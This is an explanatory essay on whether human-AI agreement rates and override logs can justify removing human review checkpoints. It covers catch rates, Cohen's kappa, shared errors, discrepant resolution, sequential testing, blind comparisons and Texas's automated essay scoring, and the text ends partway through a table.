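# Human-AI agreement and override logs as evidence for removing human review

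## What a human checkpoint does and how its value is measured

A human checkpoint is a point in a process where a person must approve, correct or repeat a decision that an AI system has made. For example, a bookkeeper may confirm the category that software has given to a payment, or a programmer may approve each command before a coding agent runs it. Organisations usually install checkpoints while a system is new and nobody knows how often it errs. After some months, the reviewers may be accepting nearly everything, and someone proposes removing the checkpoint to save money. They usually cite the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the human's decision and the AI's are the same. But how often the human and AI agree, how often the AI is right, and how much the reviewer improves the result are three different quantities, so even a precise agreement rate doesn't show whether reviewers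 improve anything.

Checkpoints are common. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of errors in AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks), cites a survey by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems in 26 fields. Of those systems, 68% run at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 74% rely mainly on human evaluation.

### Forms of checkpoint

The power to change the outcome makes someone a checkpoint. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) defines the "human in the loop" as a decision-maker who keeps the discretion to override the AI's recommendation. A person can have that discretion at several points in the process.

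Under approval before action, the AI does nothing until a person consents. Atlassian's *Human-in-the-loop patterns for AI agents in Jira* recommends this form for high-risk or irreversible steps. Under second reading, a person judges the same case as the AI, sometimes without seeing its answer, and a rule settles any disagreement. Many breast-screening programmes already have two people read each mammogram, so an AI can replace one of them. Under review after action, the AI acts at once and a person inspects the result later, which helps only to the extent that someone can still undo the harm. In a sampled audit, a person inspects a fraction of cases. An auditor who sees 5% of the cases and spots 80% of the errors among them catches 4% of all errors, so an audit is mainly useful for estimating the error rate and noticing when it rises.

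Writers on governance also classify these arrangements by how far the person is from each decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a person in the loop, who approves each decision; a person on the loop, who monitors and steps in for exceptions; and a person over the loop, who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. In-the-loop control is the strongest and slowest, and it turns into rubber-stamping when volume is high. Over-the-loop control can handle high volume but reveals harm to individuals late. For any of these forms, *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in language-model applications, distinguishes ceremonial review, a formal sign-off, from substantive review, in which the reviewer questions the evidence and reasoning.

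### The four possible outcomes

Suppose every recommendation is either correct or wrong, and rejecting a wrong one produces the right decision. Each case then falls into one of four cells.

| Reviewer's decision | AI's recommendation is correct | AI's recommendation is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Correct acceptance | Missed error |
| Overrides | Wrong override | Caught error |

The agreement rate is the share of all cases in the "accepts" row. Overrides, in which the reviewer rejects or changes the AI's recommendation, fill the other row. A wrong override replaces a correct recommendation with an incorrect decision. The catch rate is the share of the AI's wrong recommendations that the reviewer overrides. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) gives the standard terms used in much of the research literature, which are over-reliance for accepting incorrect advice (a missed error)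 and under-reliance for rejecting correct advice (a wrong override).

An override log records each review: what the AI advised, what the human decided, and usually when and why. The log gives the totals of the two rows (accepted and overridden) but not of the columns, because someone would have to establish separately which recommendations were correct. A missed error looks the same in the log as a correct acceptance. Agreement also does not show that the advice influenced the person, who, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes, may have held the same opinion anyway.

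The catch rate is not enough on its own either, since a reviewer who rejects everything has a catch rate of 100%. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats oversight as a signal detection task, in which an observer must pick out real signals from noise. A reviewer who merely becomes more suspicious will catch more errors but also override more correct advice. To catch more errors without overriding more correct advice, the reviewer must get better at telling good advice from bad.

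Sinha and Pandey (2026) argue in *Knowing What You Know* that the most valuable reviewer corrects the model when it is wrong and only then, and that speed, volume of work and agreement with colleagues are no substitute. They studied their own company's bookkeeping software, whose human reviewers confirmed the model's prediction unchanged in 71% of 541,621 reviews. The reviewers' decisions are used in the next round of training, so a mistake that a reviewer confirms stays in the data, and a needless correction adds a new one.

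### Two reviewers with nearly equal agreement rates

An AI makes 10,000 recommendations, and 200 of them are wrong. With no reviewer, 200 errors go through.

Reviewer A catches 40 of the AI's 200 errors and wrongly overrides 100 of its 9,800 correct recommendations. That makes 140 overrides, so A agrees with the AI in 9,860 of 10,000 cases, or 98.6%. A misses 160 errors and adds 100 new ones, for a total of 260, which is worse than the 200 there would be without a reviewer.

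Reviewer B also makes 100 wrong overrides but catches 160 of the AI's errors. B overrides 260 recommendations and agrees with the AI in 97.4% of cases. The 40 missed errors and the 100 wrong overrides add up to 140 errors, 30% fewer than the AI makes alone.

| | Errors caught | Errors missed | Wrong overrides | Agreement rate | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 0 | 200 | 0 | n/a | 200 |
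| Reviewer A | 40 | 160 | 100 | 98.6% | 260 |
| Reviewer B | 160 | 40 | 100 | 97.4% | 140 |
| Perfect reviewer | 200 | 0 | 0 | 98.0% | 0 |

The agreement rates of A and B differ by 1.2 percentage points, but a count of errors supports removing A and keeping B. The perfect reviewer's agreement rate is exactly halfway between theirs. The agreement rate therefore does not rank the three by quality, because the worst has the highest rate and the best has the second highest.

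Schoeffer and colleagues write the AI's own accuracy as correct acceptances plus wrong overrides, and the final accuracy as correct acceptances plus caught errors. The difference, caught errors minus wrong overrides, is what the reviewer adds to accuracy. The thousands of cases on which human and AI agreed cancel out. The agreement rate gives only the total number of overrides, not how many were correct. Reviewer A's 140 overrides could all have been catches, which would leave 60 errors, or all wrong, which would leave 340. With a weaker AI the range can be much wider. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) shows that if an AI is right 66.7% of the time and people follow it 66.7% of the time, the final accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%.

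Reviewers like A also exist in practice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from a language model that was right in exactly 75% of cases. Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of the 3,840 decisions and wrong advice in 9.7%, for a total override rate of 30.5%. Their final accuracy was between 61.8% and 66.9%, depending on how the researchers displayed the advice, compared with the 75% the AI would have scored alone. The result shows that a person with full power to override can make a system less accurate. It doesn't measure how expert reviewers perform, because the participants had some experience of used cars but the researchers had excluded dealers and appraisers.

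### The value of the checkpoint

Errors often differ in how much harm they do, and a simple count ignores this. A wrong override may send a healthy patient for one more test, while a missed error leaves a tumour untreated. If a missed error does 10 units of harm and a wrong override does 1, the 200 errors do 2,000 units of harm without a reviewer. Reviewer A leaves 160 missed errors and makes 100 wrong overrides, for a total of 1,700, so A reduces the harm despite increasing the number of errors. Reviewer B brings the total down to 500. Because A makes 100 wrong overrides for 40 catches, A reduces harm only if a missed error is more than 2.5 times as harmful as a wrong override.

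The same weighting can reverse a comparison between two designs. In the car-price experiment, the fullest display, with separate assessments and explanations, led to more accurate decisions than the plainest one (66.9% against 61.8%). But participants who saw it followed the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and missed errors rose from 14.1 to 16.1 per 100 decisions. If a missed error counts ten times as much as any other error, the more accurate display has the higher weighted loss, at 178 against 165 per 100 decisions. The rise in missed errors was small enough to be chance, so this example illustrates the method and doesn't show which display is better. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) argues more generally for measuring such losses in payoffs.

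The value of the checkpoint is therefore the harm prevented by caught errors, less the harm done by wrong overrides and the cost of review. For a single case:

**Value = (e × c × M) − ((1 − e) × w × W) − R**

Here *e* is the AI's error rate, *c* the catch rate, *M* the harm of a missed error, *w* the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer overrides, *W* the harm of a wrong override, and *R* the cost of one review. For reviewer A, the first product is 0.02 × 0.20 × 10, or 0.04, and the second is 0.01, which leaves 0.03 per case before the cost of review. Reviewer A is therefore not worth keeping if one review costs more than 3% of the harm of a wrong override. For reviewer B, the limit is 15%.

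The catch rate depends on how much time reviewers spend checking. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a study of policing, argues that to find an error in a machine's analysis, the reviewer must already know the correct analysis or work it out independently. Real checking therefore takes much of the time that the AI was supposed to save, and the promised savings appear only when reviewers check less carefully. One response is to review selectively, as Muric and Minton (2026) do in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*. They let the machine decide cases where its confidence score is very high or very low and send the rest to people. In their simulations, additional review eventually yields almost no benefit.

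Under the formula, a checkpoint can also lose its value while the reviewer stays just as good. If the AI improves from 200 errors in 10,000 cases to 20, and reviewer B keeps the same habits, B catches 16 errors and makes about 102 wrong overrides. Even if catching an error counts ten times as much as a wrong override, the value before the cost of review drops from 0.15 per case to about 0.006.

### Temporary measure or lasting duty

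That decline is the best argument for treating checkpoints as temporary. On this view, a person watches the system until it has proved reliable, then moves to other work. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes "progressive autonomy" in the documentation for its coding tool Kiro, which has a supervised mode, in which a person reviews each action before it takes effect, and an autopilot mode for workflows the user trusts. KMWorld's *Humans in Loops Flows and Dialogues* proposes removing people where the AI has a clearly better record or where their presence lowers accuracy. The second case is not unusual. *Humanwashing* (2026) cites a survey by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which human-AI combinations did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

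In *The agentic enterprise*, the consultancy Board of Innovation says that a checkpoint where reviewers approve 95% or more is "confirmation theater", and that the firm should remove it or switch to spot-checks. The same checklist sensibly keeps the human where a mistake could lose a client or expose sensitive data. But the 95% rule is flawed, because when an AI is right 98% of the time, any competent reviewer approves more than 95% of its output. Reviewer B and the perfect reviewer both fail the rule. Zero overrides would be a better warning sign. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero is not reviewing.

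Others argue that the checkpoint should never expire. Atlassian rejects the idea of the human as a "temporary crutch", but on grounds of reliability. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine roles that a human may fill, several of which have nothing to do with accuracy. The human may give reasons that the affected person can contest, show respect for that person's dignity, carry responsibility for the outcome, slow the process down, or keep a job. A regulator may want a human in place for these purposes even if performance suffers somewhat. An agreement rate of 99.9% is irrelevant to these roles, just as the share of defendants who are guilty is irrelevant to a defendant's right to a hearing.

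The formula also covers protection against rare disasters, though most people would class that with the lasting duties. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 cases and does as much harm as 100,000 wrong overrides, a reviewer who would stop it half the time adds 0.5 per case. That is more than three times the value that B provides by catching ordinary errors. Nine in ten logs of 10,000 cases would contain no such failure.

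Crootof and colleagues write that some humans in the loop serve as a "liability sponge", absorbing blame for results they had no real ability to change, while others are there only to prove that somebody did something. In their account, a person who has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision can fairly bear responsibility for it. The lasting view can therefore be tested empirically, and a reviewer with eight seconds per case will probably fail the test. They also insist that nobody can assess a checkpoint without knowing what the human is there to do. If the human is there to correct errors, the temporary view is right in principle, and the decision to keep the checkpoint should depend on the terms of the formula. If the human is there to provide accountability or a chance to contest decisions, good AI performance is not a reason to remove them, although a purely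 ceremonial review is a reason to redesign the role.

Different kinds of evidence supply different terms of the formula. Agreement statistics such as kappa, which corrects for chance, describe how closely human and AI decisions match. In blind comparisons, the human decides without seeing the AI's answer, so the answer can't influence the decision. Experiments that plant known mistakes among real cases measure the catch rate and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. Override logs come from real work but don't show the correct answer in most cases. Studies of later outcomes can partly fill that gap. Trials that remove a human reader test the effect of removal directly. Organisations that have already withdrawn their reviewers in stages, within legal limits, provide the remaining evidence.

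## What an agreement rate can and cannot prove

A high agreement rate is easy to get when reviewers approve nearly every case. Two reviewers who each approve a random 98% of cases will agree on about 96% of all cases. Statisticians therefore usually correct an agreement rate for chance before they interpret it. The most common correction is Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen published in 1960.

### Agreement beyond chance

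Suppose an AI and a human reviewer each judge the same 1,000 applications, and neither sees the other's answers.

| | AI approves | AI rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approves | 965 | 15 | 980 |
| Human rejects | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |

They agree on 970 cases, or 97%. If their decisions had nothing to do with each other, both would approve 0.98 × 0.98 = 96.04% of cases and both would reject 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04%. Chance alone would therefore produce 96.08% agreement. Kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to 100% the two have covered:

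**Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

Kappa here is (0.9700 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.23. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. If the 970 agreements had been 485 approvals and 485 rejections, the agreement rate would still have been 97%, but chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.94.

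Kappa does detect one kind of bad reviewer. Someone who approves all 1,000 applications without reading them agrees with this AI 98% of the time, one percentage point more than the reviewer in the table, but has a kappa of zero.

Many decisions are grades on a scale, such as the urgency of a case from 1 to 5. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) explains that weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. On a five-point scale, a one-step difference gets a quarter of the full penalty under linear weights and a sixteenth under quadratic weights. A quadratic score can therefore stay high while the AI is regularly one step off, which matters if that step decides whether a patient is seen today. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters, even if some of them skipped cases, so it suits a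 team in which each reviewer sees only part of the queue. In the table above, alpha is almost identical to kappa.

The gap between raw agreement and kappa can reflect more than chance agreement. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 AI judges (language models that grade the output of other models) with human labels. On MT-Bench, a set of paired answers that people had ranked, judges with about 85% raw agreement had a kappa of about 0.48. The paper attributes the gap to chance agreement of about one third, but that level of chance agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. The raw figure leaves out cases that the human labelled as ties, which probably explains much of the difference. Anyone who quotes an agreement rate should state which cases it leaves out.

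### The dispute over kappa

Critics object that kappa can be very low even when two raters agree on almost everything. *AdversaBench* (2026) credits Feinstein and Cicchetti with describing this "high-agreement, low-kappa paradox" in 1990. When one answer dominates, the agreement expected by chance rises towards the observed agreement and kappa falls sharply, even if the raters broadly agree on the hard cases. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* models the effect and finds that it becomes evident once the common answer exceeds 60% of cases. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* shows that kappa can even be negative. If the five joint rejections in the table above became joint approvals, agreement would still be 97%, but kappa would be −0.02.

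The paradox also appears in real data. In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), pairs of annotators agreed on a yes/no label 89% of the time on average. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was only 0.25, with a confidence interval that included zero. Gwet's AC1, an alternative that many critics of kappa prefer, was 0.88.

AC1's estimate of chance agreement is low when one answer dominates. AC1 is 0.97 for the 1,000 applications, but it is 0.98 for the reviewer who approves everything without reading, so AC1 alone would be a poor way to tell whether reviewers are doing anything.

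A low kappa can reveal real disagreement even when the agreement rate is high. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) had three language models label answers and found high agreement but low kappa in a category that all three rarely used. The low kappa correctly showed that the models didn't agree on which answers to flag. Kappa is low in the table for the same reason, since the human and the AI each rejected 20 applications but agreed on only five of them. This disagreement matters because a checkpoint exists largely to catch such rare cases.

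Reporting approvals and refusals separately avoids most of this dispute. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) recommends reporting both the share of the comparator's positive results that are also positive on the new test and the share of its negative results that are also negative. In the table, the AI approves 98.5% of the applications that the human approves but rejects only 25% of those that the human rejects, which a manager shown only the 97% would not know.

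The FDA discourages relying on any overall measure of agreement alone, including kappa. In its hypothetical example, two tests each agree with an older method on 96.5% of 572 people. The first test detects 40 of the 59 people the older method called positive (67.8%), and the second detects 40 of 41 (97.6%). For decisions with more than two possible answers, *Measuring agreement among several raters* advises checking agreement for each category separately.

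Separate figures for each category still depend on the mix of cases. In an FDA example, quadrupling the number of healthy people in the sample raises overall agreement between two tests from 95.9% to 97.5% but lowers agreement on positives from 90.9% to 76.8%, even though neither test behaves differently on healthy or sick people. An agreement rate from a pilot on easy cases therefore can't be assumed to hold for a harder workload. Figures for a rare category are also imprecise. The human rejected only 20 of the 1,000 applications, so the 95% confidence interval for the 25% figure runs from about 11% to 47%.

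### Human-human agreement as a yardstick

If qualified people often disagree with each other, an AI can't agree with all of them. Researchers therefore compare human-AI agreement with human-human agreement on the same cases. For example, *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) uses an AI judge to detect violations in model responses. The judge agreed with six annotators 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), and the annotators agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76). The paper reasonably concludes that the judge is about as consistent with people as they are with each other. But it had only 90 human-human comparisons, so it could easily have missed a real gap of several points.

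An agreement rate means little unless it is compared with how often experts agree with each other. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found 13 studies that reported agreement between AI judges and experts, with rates from 66% to 96% and a median of 83%. A rate of 83% could match the agreement among experts on a vague task but be far below it on a clear one.

The human benchmark for an AI's agreement rate also depends on which people are compared. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), the study's author and two independent clinicians rated the same 50 AI answers. The author and one clinician agreed on 47, for a kappa of 0.88, but the two clinicians had a kappa of only 0.47 with each other. An AI with a kappa of 0.65 would be well below the first pair and well above the second. An organisation should therefore choose its comparison pairs, preferably several, before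 it sees the results.

An AI can agree with human reviewers more than they agree with each other, although people often treat human-human agreement as the upper limit. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) shows this by simulation. Two simulated annotators labelled each case partly at random, with the odds depending on the case's features, and a simple model learned from 1,000 of their labels. On new cases, the annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.16, while the model agreed with them at about 0.35. The model's agreement was higher because it always chose the likelier label, while each annotator sometimes chose the other one. The paper also cites an earlier review that found 20 real systems that exceeded human-human agreement.

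The researchers designed the simulated model to be close to the true process. When they withheld a factor that mattered enough to the annotators' labels, the model could agree with the annotators less than they agreed with each other. An AI that reads only the form may have the same disadvantage if reviewers also know the customer. But the simulation has no correct answer apart from the annotators' labels, so it can't show whether the model was right more often than they were.

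### Shared errors

For a yes/no decision, exact arithmetic connects agreement with accuracy. In every disagreement, exactly one of the two is wrong. The disagreements are therefore the errors that only the human made plus the errors that only the AI made, which means that:

**AI errors = disagreements − human errors + (2 × shared errors)**

The human and the AI disagreed on 30 of the 1,000 applications. If the human was wrong on 20 applications, the AI was wrong on between 10 (if they shared no errors) and 50 (if the AI repeated all 20). An agreement rate can therefore prove that the AI's error rate is no higher than the disagreement rate plus the human's error rate. This limit is useful when the humans are almost always right. When they are not, the AI's error rate depends on how many errors it shares with them, which the agreement rate doesn't measure.

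Two hypothetical AIs work alongside a human who is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases. The first learned from that human's past decisions and makes most of the same mistakes. The second makes few errors, and they are unrelated to the human's.

| | Imitating AI | Independent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the AI makes | 100 | 20 |
| Errors shared with the human | 80 | 2 |
| Agreement with the human | 96.0% | 88.4% |
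| Accuracy | 90% | 98% |

An organisation that required 95% agreement before removing the reviewer would accept the imitating AI and reject the far more accurate one. The FDA makes the same point about medical tests. A new test will agree poorly with the old method if it is better, but also if the old method is accurate and the new test is worse, and no statistical technique can distinguish the two cases from agreement alone. In another FDA example, a new test and an older method agree on 211 of 220 people, but both are wrong about seven of those 211. The new test makes eight errors in total, so seven of them are hidden among the agreements.

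The results of Norman and colleagues suggest that current models can also agree with people at similar rates yet differ widely in accuracy. On MT-Bench, which records human preferences, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Opus 4.6 had almost the same raw agreement with people, at 84.1% and 84.8%. On JudgeBench, whose labels record which answer is objectively correct, they scored 66.4% and 95.6%. The two benchmarks use different questions, so the subject matter could explain part of the difference, but almost none of it could have been predicted from the preference scores. A model can also be consistent without being accurate. Norman and colleagues found that one small model, Qwen 3 8B, gave almost identical verdicts when asked again, yet favored answers in one position strongly enough to move its choices from an even split to about 69% against 31%.

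When the correct answers are known, researchers can directly measure how much a person's errors overlap with an AI's. Error consistency is kappa applied to whether each was right or wrong, and it is zero when they share only as many errors as their accuracies would produce by chance. The imitating AI above scores 0.78 and the independent one scores 0. *LAION-C* (2025), an image-recognition benchmark, found values of 0.15 to 0.45 between vision models and people. On a different visual task, *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) found an average of 0.489 between pairs of people, with individual pairs ranging from 0.150 to 0.812. Two people who check each other's work may therefore share more errors than a person and an AI do, although neither study involved professional reviewers or approval decisions.

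*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) points out that error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement. This is a flaw when a task has many possible answers, such as choosing a bookkeeping category. A reviewer could easily notice such a pair of errors because the two answers differ.

Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, try to prove, without knowing any correct answers, that an AI outperforms people. Two people agree at least as often as both are right. If people tend to be right on the same cases, the average person's accuracy is at most roughly the square root of their agreement rate, given enough people. Agreement of 81% therefore means an average accuracy of at most about 90%. Xu and colleagues take the AI's agreement with the human majority as a lower bound on the AI's accuracy. If that agreement is 93%,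 the AI must be more accurate than the average person.

The second step assumes that when the majority is wrong, the AI is at least as likely to give the correct answer as to repeat the majority's mistake. The imitating AI breaks this assumption because it repeats 80 of the human's 100 errors, so its 96% agreement overstates its 90% accuracy. The method can therefore replace a full set of correct answers only if there is other evidence that the AI doesn't copy human mistakes. It also requires a margin for sampling error. At 95% confidence, the paper's formula subtracts 7.7 percentage points from an agreement rate based on 250 cases and 3.9 points from one based on 1,000.

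### Reviewing only the disagreements

Organisations often ask a senior reviewer to settle the cases on which human and AI differed. If they then recalculate the agreement rate, it will be biased upward. Suppose human and AI agreed on 970 of 1,000 applications, and the senior reviewer sides with the AI in 20 of the other 30. If the organisation corrects the human's answers in those 20 cases, agreement rises from 97% to 99%. It could not have fallen, because nobody reopened the 970 cases on which human and AI already agreed.

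In medical testing this practice is called discrepant resolution, and the FDA advises against using it to revise results. In its example of 220 people, a third test settles the nine disagreements between two tests, and apparent agreement rises from 95.9% to 99.5%. The new test's true accuracy is only 96.4%, because both tests were wrong about seven other people, whom the third test didn't check. The FDA notes that even settling disagreements by coin flip would raise the agreement rate. With nine disagreements, it would rise to about 98% on average.

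*Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, likewise reports that experts typically advise against the method because it gives biased estimates, but laboratories still use it. In *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel*, researchers investigated 62 disagreements between a new test and its comparators, then reported an improved positive agreement of 95.3%. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* describes a better approach. An independent laboratory retested the disputed samples without knowing the original results, and the researchers reported its findings separately, leaving the main agreement figures unchanged.

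Settling disagreements can show whether the human or the AI is right more often when they differ. To estimate the AI's error rate, someone must also check a random sample of the agreements against a trustworthy standard. Suppose the senior reviewer finds that the AI was wrong in 10 of the 30 disagreements, then checks 100 of the 970 agreements and finds three in which the human and the AI were both wrong. That 3% rate implies about 29 shared errors among all 970 agreements, so the AI made about 39 errors in total, nearly four times the number found among the disagreements. The 95% confidence interval for the total is wide, from about 20 to 92, mostly because the reviewer checked only 100 of the agreements.

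### How many clean reviews are enough

A team may also point to a long run without errors. Suppose the AI decided 250 cases, someone established the correct answer for each, and the AI was right every time. Its true error rate could still be well above zero, with a 95% upper bound of 1.2%. This bound is the error rate *p* at which the probability of *n* correct decisions in a row, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, falls to 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a good approximation, known as the rule of three. To bring the bound down to 0.1%, a team needs about 3,000 cases without an error.

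A single error increases the number of cases needed. With one error in 250 cases, the upper bound on the error rate is about 1.9%. Lowering it to 0.1% would take about 4,700 cases in total, with no further errors.

These figures apply to verified cases, but override logs record only the errors that reviewers noticed. Suppose the AI's true error rate is 1% and the reviewer never overrides a correct decision. If the reviewer catches every error, the probability of 250 reviews without an override is 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 8%, so a clean run would be fairly good evidence that the error rate is lower than 1%. If the reviewer catches only one error in five, overrides occur in 0.2% of cases and the probability of a clean run rises to 0.998²⁵⁰, or about 61%, so a clean run would be much weaker evidence.

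Dividing the upper bound by the catch rate corrects for this.

| Reviews without an override | Upper bound if the reviewer catches every error | Upper bound if the reviewer catches one in five |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 6.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 15,000 | 0.02% | 0.1% |

The log doesn't contain the catch rate, so a team that has only the log can't tell which column applies. If the reviewer approves everything, no number of clean reviews can put an upper limit on the error rate.

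The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent and resemble future ones. If the 250 cases came from 25 customers, and the AI is either right or wrong about all of a customer's cases, the team has only 25 independent observations, and the upper bound rises to about 11%. If the cases are 3,000 routine renewals, they give almost no information about the AI's error rate on unusual applications.

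### Checking the results repeatedly

The 8% figure applies to a single block of 250 cases that the team chose in advance. A manager may instead watch the log and propose removing the reviewer after the first run of 250 clean reviews. Even if the reviewer catches every error, an AI with a 1% error rate has about a 28% chance of producing such a run within its first 500 cases. Such a run is certain to occur eventually, and takes about 1,130 cases on average. If the reviewer catches one error in five, it takes only about 325 cases on average.

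The simplest protection is to plan the number of checks in advance and set a stricter standard for each. With five planned checks at 99% confidence, the chance of wrongly clearing the AI at any of them is at most 5%. The stricter standard raises the upper bound after 250 verified clean cases from 1.2% to 1.8%.

A sequential test lets a team check the results after every case. Abraham Wald developed the classic version, the sequential probability ratio test, during the Second World War. The team first chooses an acceptable error rate, such as 0.1%, and an unacceptable one, such as 1%. After each case, it divides the probability of the results so far under the acceptable rate by their probability under the unacceptable rate. The ratio starts at 1. Each correct decision multiplies it by 0.999/0.99, an increase of about 0.9%, and each error divides it by 10. If the ratio reaches 20, the team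 accepts the AI. If it falls to 1/20, the team stops the test and keeps the reviewer.

An AI with no errors passes after 332 cases. A fixed-length test that rules out a 1% error rate at 95% confidence needs 299, so letting the team check the results at any time adds only 33 cases. Each error adds about 254 correct decisions to the requirement, and two errors in the first 150 cases end the test. If the true error rate is 1%, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the team checks.

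That guarantee holds only if the team knows about every error. If the test counts only overrides as errors, and the reviewer catches one error in five, the other four count as correct decisions. An AI with a 1% error rate would then pass the test more than 80% of the time.

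## Blind comparisons of human and AI decisions

Override logs miss errors partly because reviewers see the AI's answer before they decide. In a blind comparison, a person and the AI judge the same cases separately, and someone compares their answers afterwards. Suppose a reviewer working alone would disagree with the AI in 10% of cases, but accepts the AI's answer in half of those cases after seeing it. Because of this influence, the log will show 95% agreement, while a blind comparison of the same cases will show 90%.

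### Stored cases and shadow mode

The easiest blind comparison to run uses stored cases. The team takes cases that people decided before the AI was introduced, gives the AI the same files without the decisions, and compares the results. The team can test thousands of cases in a day, but the AI may have seen some of them in training, and the rules may have changed since people decided them. Old files can also reveal the decision, for example in a note that someone added afterward.

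In shadow mode, the AI and the human receive live cases at the same time. The AI records its answer where the human can't see it, and only the human's decision takes effect. This takes longer but tests the AI on the current workload, including incomplete forms and unusual requests. The team should keep the same version of the AI throughout and decide in advance which differences count as disagreements. The count should include cases the AI doesn't answer, because someone will still have to handle them after human review ends.

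Like any agreement rate, neither version shows whether the human or the AI was right. A blind comparison also can't measure how many errors a reviewer catches when shown the AI's answer, because the reviewer never sees that answer.

Shadow mode also doesn't test how the AI behaves once it works alone. When a customer complaint takes ten steps to handle, the customer responds to what the human wrote, so the AI is tested only on situations that people created, and its own early mistakes never make the later steps harder. If the AI is being tested on applications, applicants also have no reason yet to learn what it favors. Trials that remove a human reader, as in medical screening, can answer some of these questions.

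### Written criteria in essay scoring

Testing companies have used software to score written answers for more than twenty years, and they have unusually explicit criteria for replacing human scorers. Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, set out the best-known ones. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, restate the three numerical thresholds, which are still in wide use:

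- The quadratic weighted kappa between engine and human scores should be at least 0.70.
- It should be less than 0.10 below the weighted kappa between two human scorers.
- The engine's mean score should differ from the human mean by less than 0.15 standard deviations.

The first threshold is a convention. A correlation of 0.70 means that the engine accounts for about half of the variance in human scores (0.7² = 0.49). The second matters most where people agree closely. If two human scorers have a kappa of 0.90, the engine needs more than 0.80, but if their kappa is 0.75, the floor of 0.70 is the stricter requirement. The third detects an engine that is consistently harsh or lenient, which a correlation alone would not reveal.

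Besides agreement, Williamson and colleagues' framework covers whether the engine suits the purpose of the test, how its scores relate to independent measures, whether it works across different tasks and test forms, and how it affects subgroups. The independent measures are especially useful for deciding on a human checkpoint, because they can give some indication of who is right when the human and the engine disagree.

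Comparing an engine with one human scorer can understate its quality, since a single scorer's marks are partly noise. Casabianca and colleagues estimate how well the engine predicts the average mark that many scorers would give:

**Correlation with the average human mark = engine-human correlation / √(human-human correlation)**

In a task where students described a picture, two human scorers' marks correlated at 0.82, and the engine's marks correlated at about 0.90 with a single scorer's. Dividing 0.90 by the square root of 0.82 gives an estimated correlation of 0.99 between the engine's marks and the average human mark. The engine therefore predicted the average mark better than an individual scorer did. But if human scorers as a group give high marks for the wrong things, an engine that matches them this closely will too.

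### Texas's state tests

Texas has used these criteria on a large scale. Since a redesign, its state school tests, known as STAAR, have had six to seven times as many questions with written answers. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the state hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 but expected to need fewer than 2,000 in 2024.

Texas first tested its automated scoring engine on answers from spring 2023 that only people had scored. According to Education Service Center Region 13's *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts* (2024), the engine matched human scores at least as often as human scorers matched each other. By December 2023, the engine was scoring essays in live tests, and people also scored about 25% of answers.

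After that first round, Texas AFT, a teachers' union that opposed the change, pointed out that about eight in ten written answers in one English exam had received zero, compared with about a quarter the previous spring, when people scored everything. The state replied that many students who take the test in autumn have already failed it once. Both the students and the scorer had changed, so the comparison can't show which caused the rise in zeros. Blind human scores for a random sample of the autumn answers could have separated the two effects.

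The Texas Education Agency published results of that kind for the following spring in *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, which covers 9.7 million answers. The engine gave the final score to 71.8% of them and people to 28.2%. Human scorers did not see the engine's score, and theirs always replaced it. They received about 10% of all answers at random, another 16% because the engine had low confidence in its score, and about 2% because the answer or its score looked unusual. The random sample measures the engine's agreement with people across the whole workload, while the other two groups keep human review for the answers the engine is most likely to score wrongly.

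For short answers, the averages across 16 questions were:

| | Two human scorers | Engine and human |
|---|---|---|
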